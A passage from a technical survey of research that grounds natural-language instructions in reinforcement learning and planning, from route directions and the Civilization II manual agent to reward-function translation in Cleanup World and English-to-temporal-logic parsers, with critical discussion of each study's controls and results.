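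The agent takes the speaker's utterances in order. After each one, it chooses a landmark and the side on which to pass it, or stays where it is. Its reward is a weighted sum of three terms: whether the drawn route makes the same move between landmarks, whether the drawn route passes the landmark on the same side, and how many words of the utterance occur in the landmark's name. The first two terms use the drawn routes as demonstrations, and the third is a hand-written word match like the one for Windows.

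Vogel and Jurafsky estimated Q-values as a weighted sum of about 200 features. Many of these paired one of 16 spatial words, such as "above" or "left", with the direction of movement or the side of the landmark. They trained the weights with SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates each estimate using the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best available action.

The agent trained on 96 conversations and was tested on 32, with maps it had not seen. The score for visiting landmarks in the right order was F1, which averages the share of the agent's moves that were right and the share of the route's moves that it found. SARSA scored 48.2, the policy gradient method from the Windows work 36.4, and a baseline that always went to the nearest landmark 32.2. The scores for passing landmarks on the correct side were closer, at 61.2, 57.9 and 52.2.

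The learned weights show that the agent tended to pass north of a landmark when the instructions included "above", but also to be moving south, which suggests that people use the word when they are already above something. The agent had trouble with "right", which the speakers also used as a filler word.

The baseline is a weak control for language because it neither uses the words nor learns anything. The agent also had features for which landmark was closest, and training on those alone would have shown how much the directions helped. Vogel and Jurafsky did not report such a test, so it is unclear how much of the 16-point gain came from understanding the speaker.

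### The Civilization II manual

Unlike a help article, which lists the steps to take, a game manual mostly gives advice that applies in some situations, and the player has to work out which. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) built an agent that used the official manual of Civilization II, a turn-based strategy game in which players build cities, develop technologies and fight for territory. They had presented the method at a conference in 2011, and the 2012 journal article adds experiments and corrects some results.

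The agent played Freeciv, an open-source version of the game, on a small map against the built-in computer opponent. A player controls about 18 units on average, each with about 15 possible actions, which makes some 10²¹ combinations per turn. The agent therefore chose each unit's action separately.

The agent chooses its actions by Monte-Carlo search. Before every real turn, it copies the current game and plays 500 simulated continuations, called roll-outs, of 20 turns each against the built-in opponent. Finishing the game would take too long, so the agent rates each outcome by the ratio of its own game score to its opponent's. It uses a Q-function to choose most of the moves in the roll-outs and improves the function after each roll-out. The agent then plays the action with the best average outcome.

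The manual enters through this Q-function, a neural network that handles the text in three stages:

1. It picks a sentence. For each candidate action, the network assigns a probability to every one of the manual's 2,083 sentences, using features that combine the sentence's words with the game state and the action. It then draws one sentence.
2. It labels the words in that sentence as describing an action, describing a state, or background. The label depends on the word, its part of speech and its place in the sentence's grammar, which a standard parser works out beforehand.
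3. It estimates the value of the action as a weighted sum of features, many of which combine the action, the game state and the labelled words.

In one example from the paper, a settlers unit can either irrigate the land or build a city. The network has picked a sentence about irrigation and labelled "irrigate" and "settler" as action words and "land" and "city" as state words. The option to irrigate turns on a feature that pairs irrigating with the action word "irrigate", while the option to build a city turns on a separate feature that pairs city-building with the same word. If roll-outs in which settlers irrigate score better, the weight on the first feature rises, and the agent comes to favour irrigating whenever it picks a similar sentence.

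Each roll-out changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the network predicts a score ratio of 1.0 for irrigating and the roll-out ends at 1.2. With the researchers' learning rate of 0.0001, the weight of each active feature rises by 0.00002. But 500 roll-outs of 20 turns with 18 units give 180,000 decisions to learn from before every real turn. The same prediction errors also train the weights for picking sentences and labelling words, so the agent learns to read with the game score as its only feedback.

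The agent also resets all its weights to zero on every new turn, so it loses any connection it has found between a word such as "irrigate" and the game. The researchers chose this because carrying the weights over did not help in their experiments. They suspect that the game changes too much, for example when a new technology becomes available.

The researchers gave the agent some initial help in linking the manual to the game. Of the game's 256 text labels, 135 also occur in the manual, and some features test for these overlaps. Without this help, the agent's win rate within 100 turns fell from 53.7% to 49.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the agent seems to have learned most of the grounding from the score and the simulator.

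### How much of the gain came from the manual

An agent with more parameters may play better even if the text doesn't help it. Branavan and colleagues tested for this with several versions of the agent. The 100-turn figures come from 200 games per version and have standard errors of about 3 points. The full-game figures come from 100 games and have standard errors of 4 to 5 points.

| Agent | Won within 100 turns | Won full game |
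|---|---|---|
| Game features only, linear Q-function | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Hidden variables added, no text | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Full network, scrambled manual | 40.3% | not reported |
| Manual, sentence choice without word labels | 46.7% | not reported |
| Full network, real manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The 100-turn test is strict because unfinished games count as not won. The built-in opponent won none of its games against itself on this test.

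The most informative control is a scrambled manual, which has the same words as the real one in random positions. The network's size and the word frequencies stay the same, but the text contains no advice to follow. The agent given this manual still won 40.3% of its games. On this test, the full agent's win rate was 36 percentage points higher than the simplest agent's. Most of this gain, 23 points, came from the richer model without any readable text. The other 13 points depended on the manual's sentences being intact, and they are statistically significant, so the agent did get something from the manual.

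The researchers' headline claim is an improvement of 34 points in full games, from 31.5% for the agent with hidden variables but no text to 65.4%. They reported no full games with a scrambled manual. In the 100-turn test, the scrambled manual alone closed about half of the gap between the same two agents, so the text probably contributed less than 34 points.

The 2011 paper had reported higher win rates in full games, 78.8% with the manual and 62.2% for the text-free agent with hidden variables. Journalists repeated the first figure, and Rose (2011) wrote in *Game Developer* that the computer had won 79% of its games. A bug in Freeciv had inflated the win rates of all versions by crashing some games partway through, more often when the agent was losing. Branavan and colleagues fixed the bug and reran the games for the journal article. The win rates fell, but the gap between the two agents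 doubled, from about 17 percentage points to 34.

*Non-Linear Monte-Carlo Search in Civilization II* (2011), by the same three researchers, instead presents the non-linear Q-function as the main advance and the use of manuals as a further advantage. The control results fit that description better.

The evidence for the word labels is weaker. Adding them raised the win rate from 46.7% to 53.7%, a difference that the 2011 paper did not count as significant. Random labels gave 44%. Removing all grammatical information from the labelling step lowered the rate to 39.6%, but removing only the information about which word each word depends on lowered it to 33.0%. There is no obvious reason why removing less information would lower the win rate more, so the ranking of these versions is weak evidence.

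The manual mattered most early in the game. To test whether the agent chose relevant sentences, the researchers mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The agent picked a manual sentence 71.8% of the time over the whole 100 turns and 94.2% of the time in the first 25, compared with 50% expected by chance. An agent that had the manual for only the first 50 turns won 53.3% of its games, about the same as one that had it throughout. The researchers attribute this to the manual being written for first-time players, with little strategy for later stages.

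All versions of the agent learned the same basic strategy of building an army quickly and capturing the opponent's cities, but some carried it out better than others. The agent could not learn more elaborate plans because it chose each unit's action separately and its score-based reward favoured the fastest route to a win. The manual therefore helped the agent find good moves within a strategy that it also discovered without text.

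The method depends on a simulator that can copy the current game and play it forward thousands of times, which few tasks outside games provide. The program in *Learning High-Level Planning from Text* (Branavan, Kushman and colleagues, 2012) got its feedback from a planner instead. It extracted preconditions from text, meaning statements that one thing must be in place before another is possible, and learned which extractions were right from whether the resulting plans worked. In a complex virtual world, the extracted preconditions had an F-score of 66%, against 65% for a system trained on human annotations.

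## Translating English commands into reward functions, 2011–2015

Programs that carried out instructions from help articles and map routes learned to translate each sentence into actions. This works when an article names the buttons to click, but someone who wants a chair in another room will usually just ask for it to be moved there, and the right actions depend on where the chair, the doors and the robot are. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) write that earlier systems translated commands into action sequences that often fitted only one situation. They argue that a system should instead translate the command into a reward function and leave the actions to a planner, an algorithm that calculates a policy from a known model of the environment.

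Suppose a robot has learned that "take the chair to the red room" means two steps north and five pushes east. If someone moves the chair by one square, the robot will miss it. A reward of 1 for having the chair in the red room is still correct, and a planner can use it to find new moves. The same reward is also correct for a robot that rolls and turns instead of stepping north and east.

### Commands as robot programs

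In 2012, Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues at the University of Washington trained a semantic parser to turn route directions into programs in a small formal language, Robot Control Language (*Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System*). For example, the parser turns "Go left to the end of the hall" into a program that tells the robot to turn left and then keep moving forward until there is nothing ahead or the next place ahead is a room.

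The program is more flexible than a fixed list of moves because it checks the robot's surroundings as it runs, so the robot can follow it through a building without having a map. The parser learned from 418 English instructions by non-experts, each paired with a program an expert wrote. In cross-validation, its F1 score for reproducing the expert's exact program was 71.8%.

The researchers then simulated a robot following directions in a complex building, using directions from people whose sentences they had left out of the training data. The robot succeeded on 66.3% of 1,000 short routes, each described in one sentence, and on 48.9% of 200 longer routes, whose descriptions averaged five sentences. Reaching the destination by a route other than the one described counted as a failure. The robot did not try to recover when something unexpected happened, such as finding no opening on the left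 after being told to turn left. Matuszek and colleagues expected such recovery to improve the results notably.

A planner would handle some of these surprises, because it chooses actions for whatever state the robot is in. But it needs a map, which this robot did not have. Route directions also specify a path, which a reward given only at the destination would ignore. The case for reward functions is therefore strongest for commands that describe a result in a known environment.

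### Tasks as tests on objects

The group that included James MacGlashan, Monica Babeş-Vroman and Michael Littman needed a reward function that would apply in any house. They built it from an object-oriented MDP, in which a state is a collection of objects. Each object belongs to a class, such as room or block, and has attributes, such as position and colour. The designer also writes propositional functions, which are true-or-false tests on these objects. For example, blockInRoom(b, r) is true when block b's position is inside room r.

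Their test environment, Cleanup World, is a grid of coloured rooms connected by doorways. The agent pushes toys or furniture by walking into them, but cannot push an object that has a wall or another object behind it.

A reward function for one chair and one room would be useless in a house with different objects. The group therefore wrote tasks with variables in place of the objects, which they call lifted tasks:

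R = 1 if blockInRoom(?o, ?r) is true after the action, and 0 otherwise

Here ?o can stand for any movable object and ?r for any room. Replacing the variables with objects from the current state gives a grounded task, which a planner can solve.

### What a demonstration reveals

The group collected commands paired with demonstrations of someone carrying them out, rather than asking experts for formal translations. The program had to infer which task each demonstration showed. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour.

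Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, her doctoral dissertation, sets out a method that she and other colleagues had published in 2011. It assumes that a demonstrator usually, but not always, picks the better action:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over the available actions a′, and a larger β means a more reliable demonstrator. For each candidate reward function, the program solves the MDP to get the Q-values, then multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrated actions. The reward function with the highest product best explains the demonstration.

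Suppose the robot is three moves from the red room, and the demonstrator makes it step away from that room, towards a chair. If the task is to enter the room and the discount factor γ is 0.9, stepping towards the room has a value of 0.9² = 0.81 and stepping away has a value of 0.9⁴ = 0.66. With a softmax parameter β of 10 and only these two moves to choose from, the probability of stepping away is 0.18. If the task is instead to deliver the chair, which takes eight moves starting towards the chair and ten starting the other way, the probability of the same step is 0.71. Observing that step therefore multiplies the odds of the chair task over the room task by about four.

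Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, combined this evidence with the words of the command. Their simplest model gives every task its own probability for each word and ignores word order. They trained it by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the hidden facts and re-estimating the probabilities from those guesses. For a sentence S with demonstration T, the guess about the task is

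Pr(R | S, T) ∝ Pr(R) × Pr(T | R) × Π Pr(w | R)

where the product runs over the words w of the sentence. The program then raises the probability of each word under the tasks that its sentences probably described, and repeats both steps.

The researchers trained this model on six sentences, three for taking a star to the green room and three for going there. For the new command "Go to green room", the product of the word probabilities was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ under the going task and 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ under the star task, so the agent chose correctly. For "Go with the star to green", the figures were 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 8.25 × 10⁻⁷, and the agent went to the green room without the star because the word "go" outweighed the mention of the star.

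Six training sentences can only illustrate the method, and these were unusually clean because the researchers had picked, simplified and trimmed them by hand. The researchers had collected instructions by showing animations of the agent to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asking them to write the matching instruction. According to Vroman, about a third of the workers' instructions were badly malformed or inappropriate.

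### A translation model for tasks

In *Translating English to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014) described a fuller model, combined it with two language models, and tested it on commands from a user study. A workshop paper from the same year, *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, 2014), gives the model's equations and a worked example.

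The model describes how a command could arise. Someone has a lifted task l in mind, fills it in with objects to get a grounded task t, picks some true descriptions c of those objects, and expresses l and c as an English sentence e. The program works backwards from the sentence and the initial state s:

Pr(t | e, s) ∝ Σ Pr(l | s) Pr(t | s, l) Σ Pr(c | s, l, t) Pr(e | l, c)

The outer sum runs over lifted tasks and the inner sum over descriptions. The first three probabilities are uniform over the options the state allows, so the program only has to learn the last one, the probability of an English sentence given a task and its descriptions.

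MacGlashan and colleagues treat this as translation between languages, using IBM Model 2, a statistical model from the early 1990s. They write the task and descriptions as a string of symbols m. The model has one set of probabilities for which symbol produces which word, and another for which position in the string each position in the sentence corresponds to. Apart from a factor for the sentence's length,

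Pr(e | m) = Π Σ Pr(j | i) × Pr(eᵢ | mⱼ)

The product runs over the words eᵢ of the sentence and the sum over the symbols mⱼ of the string. Because the model has separate probabilities for "red" and "chair", what it learns about a word in one command carries over to other commands.

Take the command "take the yellow chair to the red room" in a house with a red, a green and a blue room, one yellow chair and one blue chair:

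1. The designer has supplied two lifted tasks, taking a block to a room and going to a room. Two chairs and three rooms give six grounded tasks of the first kind, and there are three of the second, so the program has nine candidates.
2. For each candidate, the program lists the descriptions that are true in this house. The yellow chair can be isYellow but not isBlue.
3. It turns each combination into a string. The correct task yields "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room", among others.
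4. It scores each string against the sentence. Suppose isYellow produces the word "yellow" with probability 0.3, every other symbol produces it with probability 0.01, and all positions are equally likely. In the seven-symbol string above, "yellow" has a probability of (0.3 + 6 × 0.01)/7, or about 0.05. For the blue chair, the string has isBlue in place of isYellow, and the probability is 0.01. The word "red" separates the rooms in the same way.
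5. The program adds up the scores for each grounded task, and the most likely one, blockInRoom with the yellow chair and the red room, becomes the reward function.
6. The planner finds the shortest way to make the test true. The robot walks round to the far side of the chair and pushes it through the doorways.

This reward is as sparse as possible, but that causes no difficulty here because the planner has a model of what each action does. It can use that model to search for the goal, whereas a reinforcement learner would have to reach the goal by chance.

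To train the translation model, the program runs inverse reinforcement learning on every demonstration, then pairs the demonstration's command with each possible string, weighted by the string's probability given the demonstration. Expectation-maximization trains the model on these weighted pairs. A single demonstration with a yellow chair cannot show whether "yellow" refers to the colour or the shape. A second one with a yellow bag makes the colour more likely, because isYellow occurs in both and the test for a chair occurs in only one.

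### Accuracy and transfer

The notes for MacGlashan's public code for the project, *commandsToTasks*, put the accuracy of the IBM Model 2 version at about 85% on the Mechanical Turk commands. The program was trained on those same commands, so the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. The code also includes a leave-one-out test, which trains on all commands except one and tests on that one, but the notes don't include a result for it. According to the notes, IRL was often the computational bottleneck, and MacGlashan usually spread the leave-one-out test over a cluster of computers.

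The 2015 paper reports that the trained model worked in new environments and on a robot whose actions differed from those used in training. Both kinds of transfer are possible because the reward function is defined over objects and rooms, not actions. A new robot needs no new training sentences, but it does need a model of what its own actions do and a way to tell from its sensors whether a block is in a room. Later evidence from neural networks supports the general claim. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) found that rewards learned from demonstrations transferred to new tasks and environments, while a policy trained directly on the instructions did poorly.

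### Training by reward and punishment

Demonstrating a task means controlling the robot by hand, which can be slow and takes skill. The workshop paper replaces demonstrations with feedback from a person, who watches the agent try to obey a command and rewards or punishes it, as one trains a dog.

The agent treats these rewards as evidence about which task the trainer meant, rather than trying to maximize them. After a command, it plans for every possible task and starts on the most likely one. Each response from the trainer changes the probabilities of the tasks, and the agent switches as soon as another task becomes more likely. When the session ends, the program adds the command to its training data, again with a weight for each possible string, and retrains the translation model.

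Three parameters describe the trainer: the probability of staying silent after a correct action (μ⁺), the probability of staying silent after an incorrect one (μ⁻), and the probability of mistaking one for the other (ε). An action is correct for a task if it is optimal for it. The researchers tested a trainer who used both rewards and punishments (μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.7) and one who only punished (μ⁺ = 0.7, μ⁻ = 0.05). If ε is 0.1 in both cases, the model assigns these probabilities:

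| Trainer's response | Both: correct action | Both: incorrect action | Punishment only: correct action | Punishment only: incorrect action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Punishment | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.095 | 0.855 |
| Silence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.635 | 0.115 |

Silence from the first trainer carries no information, but the second is about 5.5 times as likely to stay silent after a correct action as after an incorrect one, so the agent can learn from that trainer's silence.

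In the experiment, one of the researchers gave the agent seven training commands. Four were of the form "go to the green room", and three named an object, as in "take the purple bag to the blue room". The test house contained a purple chair and a blue bag, combinations that had not appeared in training. The agent interpreted all five test commands correctly. Three of them repeated "go to" commands from training word for word, so the evidence that it had learned separate meanings for colours and shapes comes from the two commands about the new objects.

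When the trainer gave only punishment, the agent misread two of the seven training commands and got no explicit feedback on the other five. It then interpreted four of the five test commands correctly, and switched to the right task on the fifth after one punishment. MacGlashan and colleagues call these results preliminary and planned a study with novice users. The trainer in this test knew how the system worked and used very regular wording.

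### What the designer still supplied

The agent learned that "red" goes with isRed, but a programmer had written isRed and all the other tests, as well as the object classes, their attributes and the list of lifted tasks. The planner also needed to know how every action changes the state. Without a test for whether a chair is upright, the agent could not have learned "put the chair upright" from any number of demonstrations. The designer did not have to supply any vocabulary, but the agent therefore needed separate examples for every synonym. The workshop paper suggests using a dictionary to apply the meaning of one word to its synonyms.

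The hand-written tests never rewarded the agent for a chair that only looked as if it was in the red room, so false positives could come only from a wrong translation. But when the translation was wrong, the planner competently carried out the wrong task, as with the star that stayed behind.

The method also scales badly, because the agent has to plan for every task that the command might mean. With ten objects and eight rooms, the two lifted tasks above give 88 candidates. If commands could also involve moving two objects, there would be 2,880 more, each a harder planning problem. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed considering only a sample of the tasks, and teaching the words in simple houses first so that the agent could rule out most tasks in complex ones. Later work in Cleanup World used planning in layers and translated commands with neural networks. The system in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*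 (2017) still required the designer to specify every possible task in advance.

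## Commands at several levels of detail and over time, 2017–2020

The translation model for Cleanup World turned a command into a reward function, and a planner then worked out the robot's moves one grid square at a time. Planning this way becomes slow as a house fills up. In a three-room house with 77 squares, for example, a robot and three pieces of furniture that each occupy one square can be arranged in 77 × 76 × 75 × 74 ways, or about 32 million. From 2017, a group at Brown University that included Nakul Gopalan and Stefanie Tellex gave the robot coarser descriptions of the same house to plan with, and trained neural networks to pick the description that suited a command. The group then turned to commands about the order of tasks and what to avoid.

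### Planning in layers

Gopalan, desJardins and colleagues, in *Planning with Abstract Markov Decision Processes* (2017), defined the abstract MDP (AMDP) as an MDP with one extra part, a projection function F that turns every state of the detailed environment into a simpler, abstract state. The actions of an AMDP are either the robot's basic movements or subgoals, and each subgoal can have an AMDP of its own. For Cleanup World the Brown group used three layers:

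- The bottom layer has the grid squares, and the actions are single steps north, south, east and west.
- The middle layer has only rooms and doors. An action moves the robot or an object to a neighbouring room or door.
- The top layer has only rooms, and an action moves the robot or an object to a connected room.

For example, a robot in the red room is told to "go to the blue room", and the green room lies between the two. In the top layer, a state records only which room the robot and each of the three objects are in, so there are 3⁴ = 81 states instead of 32 million. The planner finds a plan with two actions, going to the green room and then to the blue room. The middle layer splits the first action into going to the door and going through it, and the bottom layer works out the steps to the door. The planner never calculates how to push a chair, because the plans in the higher layers don't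 include it.

"Move forward one step" belongs to the bottom layer. In the top layer, the robot is in the red room before and after the step, so the two states are identical and no reward function can distinguish obeying the command from ignoring it. The bottom layer could also express the blue-room command, but the planner would have to search among the 32 million arrangements. The robot therefore needs to start planning in the layer that fits the command. Gopalan and colleagues pointed out that the hierarchy allows this because the planner can start from any subgoal in it.

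In a house with three rooms, three objects and about 56 million states, the layered planner solved almost every task with about 5,000 backups, which are single updates of a value estimate. A flat planner, which works only in the bottom layer, needed 320,000. With four rooms and more than 900 million states, the layered planner needed 80,000 and the flat planner 512,000. In a house with a single object, both planners found the best plan within 500 backups, so the layers brought no benefit.

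Layered plans can be longer than necessary. In a simulated taxi task where the passenger sometimes changes destination after getting in, the layered planner took 22.5 steps on average and the flat planner 19.8, because the subgoal of driving to a place does not end until the taxi arrives. The designer also has to supply the layers, the projection functions and a model of what each abstract action does. The planner cannot backtrack if a subgoal turns out to be impossible, so the designer must make sure the abstract states can represent every kind of failure.

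### Inferring the layer together with the reward

Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, trained models to find the most probable pair of a layer l and a lifted reward function m for a command c:

l̂, m̂ = argmax Pr(l, m | c)

The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers videos of ten tasks in Cleanup World and asked for commands at one of three levels of detail. For the same kind of task, a worker might write "Go three down, four over, two up" at the lowest level and "Go to the green room" at the highest. After the researchers removed fewer than 30 unusable commands, 3,047 remained, each labeled with its level and reward function. These labels were the only link between words and rewards. A lookup table then replaced a description such as "the room that is green" with the actual room.

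The researchers compared the older translation model, IBM Model 2, with three neural networks. One ignores word order. The other two are recurrent networks. Multi-RNN has separate parameters for each layer, and Single-RNN has one output for every combination of layer and reward function. The table gives their accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation.

| Model | Correct layer | Correct reward function |
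|---|---|---|
| IBM Model 2 | 79.9% | 27.3% |
| Network without word order | 93.5% | 36.1% |
| Multi-RNN | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Single-RNN | 95.9% | 80.5% |

The words in a command are nearly enough on their own to identify the layer, but identifying the reward function also requires word order. This is partly because some tasks were sequences, such as going to one room, taking a chair to a second and returning to the first.

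The poor score of IBM Model 2 doesn't show that the original system was this bad, because Arumugam and colleagues left out that system's model of possible tasks and its inverse reinforcement learning, which they expected to improve the result. The commands were also harder, since many described individual steps.

In a second test the researchers trained Single-RNN on the commands of one layer and tested it on the others.

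| Trained on | Tested on bottom layer | Tested on middle layer | Tested on top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom layer | 77.7% | 28.1% | 23.3% |
| Middle layer | 32.8% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| Top layer | 14.2% | 58.6% | 87.9% |

A model trained on commands about rooms and doors still interprets most commands about rooms correctly, because both kinds name the destination. Step-by-step directions often don't name it, so almost no learning transfers between them and the other two kinds.

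Some of the model's errors came from how workers worded their commands. Commands such as "go south, west, north", written for a task of pushing a chair to the green room, didn't mention the chair, and the model classified them as plain navigation. It also mistook 31% of the commands to step north for commands to step south. The robot in the videos faced south, and some workers had described its direction of travel from its point of view.

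The speed tests covered only the 2,634 commands that Single-RNN interpreted correctly. In the original house, with about 16,000 states, the layered planner was at least twice as fast as the flat one on more than half the commands but slower on 23%, because setting up several small planning problems takes time. In an enlarged house with about 262,000 states, the layered planner was at least eight times as fast on more than half the commands and at least 100 times as fast on a quarter. It answered within a second on 90% of the tasks, while the flat planner took more than 20 seconds on half of them. The paper's abstract includes these last two figures but omits that they come from the enlarged house.

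Much of this speed came from using the grid distance to the subgoal as a heuristic to guide the search in the bottom layer. A flat planner could not use this heuristic for tasks with several stages. Without the heuristic, the layered planner still beat the flat one but was much slower than the full version.

### Predicting the reward template and its argument separately

The neural network Single-RNN was more accurate than the older translation model, but it had one output for each complete reward function, so it could not produce one that was missing from its training data. The translation model could handle new combinations of familiar words, such as the purple chair in the test with a human trainer.

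The Brown group's Deep Recurrent Action/Goal Grounding Network (DRAGGN), described in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, can produce combinations that never occurred in training because it splits the output in two. One part predicts a template, either a goal such as agentInRoom or an action such as goUp, and the other predicts the argument, a room or a number of steps. Suppose the training commands include "go up three" and "go down four", and the test command is "go up four". If the network gives the template goUp and the argument 4 a probability of 0.9 each, the unseen pair goUp 4 gets 0.81. Single-RNN has no output for goUp 4.

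The researchers built two versions. J-DRAGGN reads the sentence once and predicts both parts of the command from the same internal vector, while I-DRAGGN uses a separate network to read the sentence for each part. On action commands with combinations not seen in training, Single-RNN scored 0%, J-DRAGGN 20.2% and I-DRAGGN 97.0%. The J-DRAGGN figure varied by about 20 points between three training runs, so it could be close to zero. The researchers explain the gap by the shared vector, which has to represent both parts and so ties the network to combinations from training. On ordinary commands that state a goal, I-DRAGGN was slightly worse than the other two (84.9%, against 87.2% for Single-RNN and 87.9% for J-DRAGGN), but the difference is two or three of the 86 test sentences.

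The test of unseen combinations covered only directions with a number of steps, in which one word usually determines the template and another the argument, and it used the same house as the training. The researchers did not test unseen combinations of a goal and a room. They also relied on experts to split longer directions into single commands and label each one, and none of their models could follow an unsplit sentence such as "go up three steps, then down two steps, then left five steps".

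### Learning a parser from before and after states

Every command used to train DRAGGN or the models of Arumugam and colleagues was labeled with its correct interpretation, which was a reward function or, for DRAGGN's step-by-step directions, an action such as goUp 3. Williams, Rhee and colleagues (2017) removed the need for such labels in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*. They showed Mechanical Turk workers three pairs of pictures of Cleanup World and asked for one command that fitted all three. Each pair showed the states before and after the same task, with the house arranged differently from pair to pair. The resulting 500 commands and their state pairs were the only training data.

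Their parser builds a logical expression out of the meanings of the words. It uses a combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word has a category that determines what it can combine with and a small formula for its meaning. "Red" and "chair" become true-or-false tests on an object, and "the" becomes a search for the object that passes the tests. "Go by the red chair" yields

near(the agent, the object y for which red(y) and chair(y) are true)

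This expression is the reward function, which rewards the robot for being next to the red chair. The parser identifies "the red chair" from the state before the task begins, because that is when the person gives the command.

During training, the program proposes meanings for unknown words, parses the sentence and checks whether the resulting expression is false in each "before" state and true in each "after" state. It then adjusts its weights to favour parses that pass. This check needs no planner, whereas the earlier method of inferring tasks from demonstrations had to solve an MDP for every candidate.

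After training on 400 commands, the parser reached a precision of 82.7% and a recall of 77% on the other 100. These figures imply that it parsed about 93 commands, 77 of them correctly, and found no parse for about seven. With five types of task, random guessing would score below 20%. The parser therefore generalised to new wordings of familiar tasks. The grammar could also combine known words into new goals, but the experiment did not test this.

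Many of the parser's errors came from confusing "near" with "in". If the red chair is in the red room, a robot next to the chair is also in that room, so an expression for entering the room passes the check. The parser can then learn that "go by the red chair" means going to the red room, and produce a reward for standing anywhere in it. Williams and colleagues scored the test commands with the same check, so some parses counted as correct may have had the same error. They planned to collect examples that distinguish the two meanings.

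### Commands about order and avoidance

The reward functions in all these systems depend only on the current state, which doesn't suit some commands, such as "go to the red room, then the green room, and avoid the blue one". Suppose the robot starts in a corridor with the red room to the west and the green room to the east. It must go west first, then east when it returns to the corridor. But any MDP has an optimal policy that chooses each action from the current state alone, and such a policy leaves the corridor in the same direction both times. No reward on single states can therefore make the commanded route the only optimal one. If only the green room has a reward, the robot receives the same reward whether or not it visited the red room. If both rooms have rewards, the robot is also rewarded for visiting them in the wrong order.

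Avoidance alone is easier, because the designer can attach a penalty to the blue room. But the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the benefit of any shortcut through the room.

Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, therefore translated commands into linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes whole trajectories. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are true or false in each state. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) uses regions of the environment for this, such as the blue room. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) and with operators for time, mainly "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). With R, G and B for the robot being in the red, green and blue room, the command above becomes

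◇(R ∧ ◇G) ∧ □¬B

The first half requires the robot to be in the red room at some point and eventually reach the green room from there. The second half requires it never to be in the blue room. A robot that visits the green room and then stops in the red room fails the first half, and one that goes from red to green through the blue room fails the second.

To get a policy, the researchers used geometric LTL, a variant by Littman and colleagues that turns a formula into a small MDP that tracks how much of the formula the robot has fulfilled. Combining this with the MDP of the house splits the corridor into two states, one before and one after the visit to the red room. An ordinary planner can then find a policy that goes west in the first state and east in the second.

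In this variant, each operator holds only for a random number of steps, which makes planning easier but lets constraints lapse. A constraint that lapses with probability 0.01 per step has about a 50% chance of still being in force after 70 steps. In a simulated task, the robot had to move every block except the red ones from a table to a bin. It obeyed at first, but picked up a red block after some five to ten blocks had appeared.

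### Translating English into temporal logic

The translator was a pair of recurrent networks, one to encode the sentence and one to generate the formula symbol by symbol. Mechanical Turk workers wrote the training sentences after seeing pictures of correct and incorrect routes, or short videos for the block task. Workers preferred to describe the rooms the robot should pass through, even when the point was to avoid another room, so the researchers relabelled those sentences by hand with formulas that matched them. They added 356 older commands and enlarged the dataset by swapping colours in both the sentences and their formulas. This gave 3,382 commands for 39 formulas in Cleanup World and 745 for 5 formulas in the block task.

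In cross-validation, the networks produced exactly the right formula for about 93% of the original Cleanup World commands and 95% of the expanded set. On the block task, they did so for about 86% and 94%. The scores on the expanded sets may be inflated, since a test sentence can be a training sentence with the colours changed. The networks did poorly on formulas withheld entirely from training, and the researchers call this kind of generalisation an open challenge. The networks also sometimes wrote the right type of formula with the rooms reversed, which would send the robot to the room it should avoid.

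The printed examples also contain a mistake. They translate "go to the blue room but avoid the red room" as ◇B ∧ ¬□R. Read strictly, ¬□R only forbids staying in the red room forever, whereas □¬R forbids entering it. The mistake would not affect accuracy scores, because a network that reproduces the first formula counts as correct. The researchers report that their physical robot avoided rooms on command, so the mistake may be only in the notation, but it shows that a person who writes formulas by hand can get "avoid" wrong.

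Oh, Patel and colleagues (2019) combined temporal logic with planning in layers in *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications*. Their system could follow commands such as "go to the kitchen before going to the second floor", which refers to two layers because one destination is a room and the other is a whole floor. The 2017 system could not handle such commands. Oh and colleagues collected 810 commands for 27 temporal logic formulas and expanded them to 6,185 commands for 343 formulas.

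### A parser trained without formulas

Formulas are hard to collect because only people who know the logic can write them. Two groups trained parsers without formulas, using only sentences and demonstrations. *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications* (Patel, Pavlick and Tellex, 2020) reported an average accuracy of 76.9%. *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics* (Wang, Ross and colleagues, 2020) used a grid world with fruit to pick up and landmarks to visit, and paired each sentence with three demonstrations in different maps.

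Their parser proposes formulas for a sentence and learns from three kinds of feedback:

1. A program converts the formula into an automaton that accepts or rejects trajectories. If it rejects any of the three demonstrations, the formula earns nothing.
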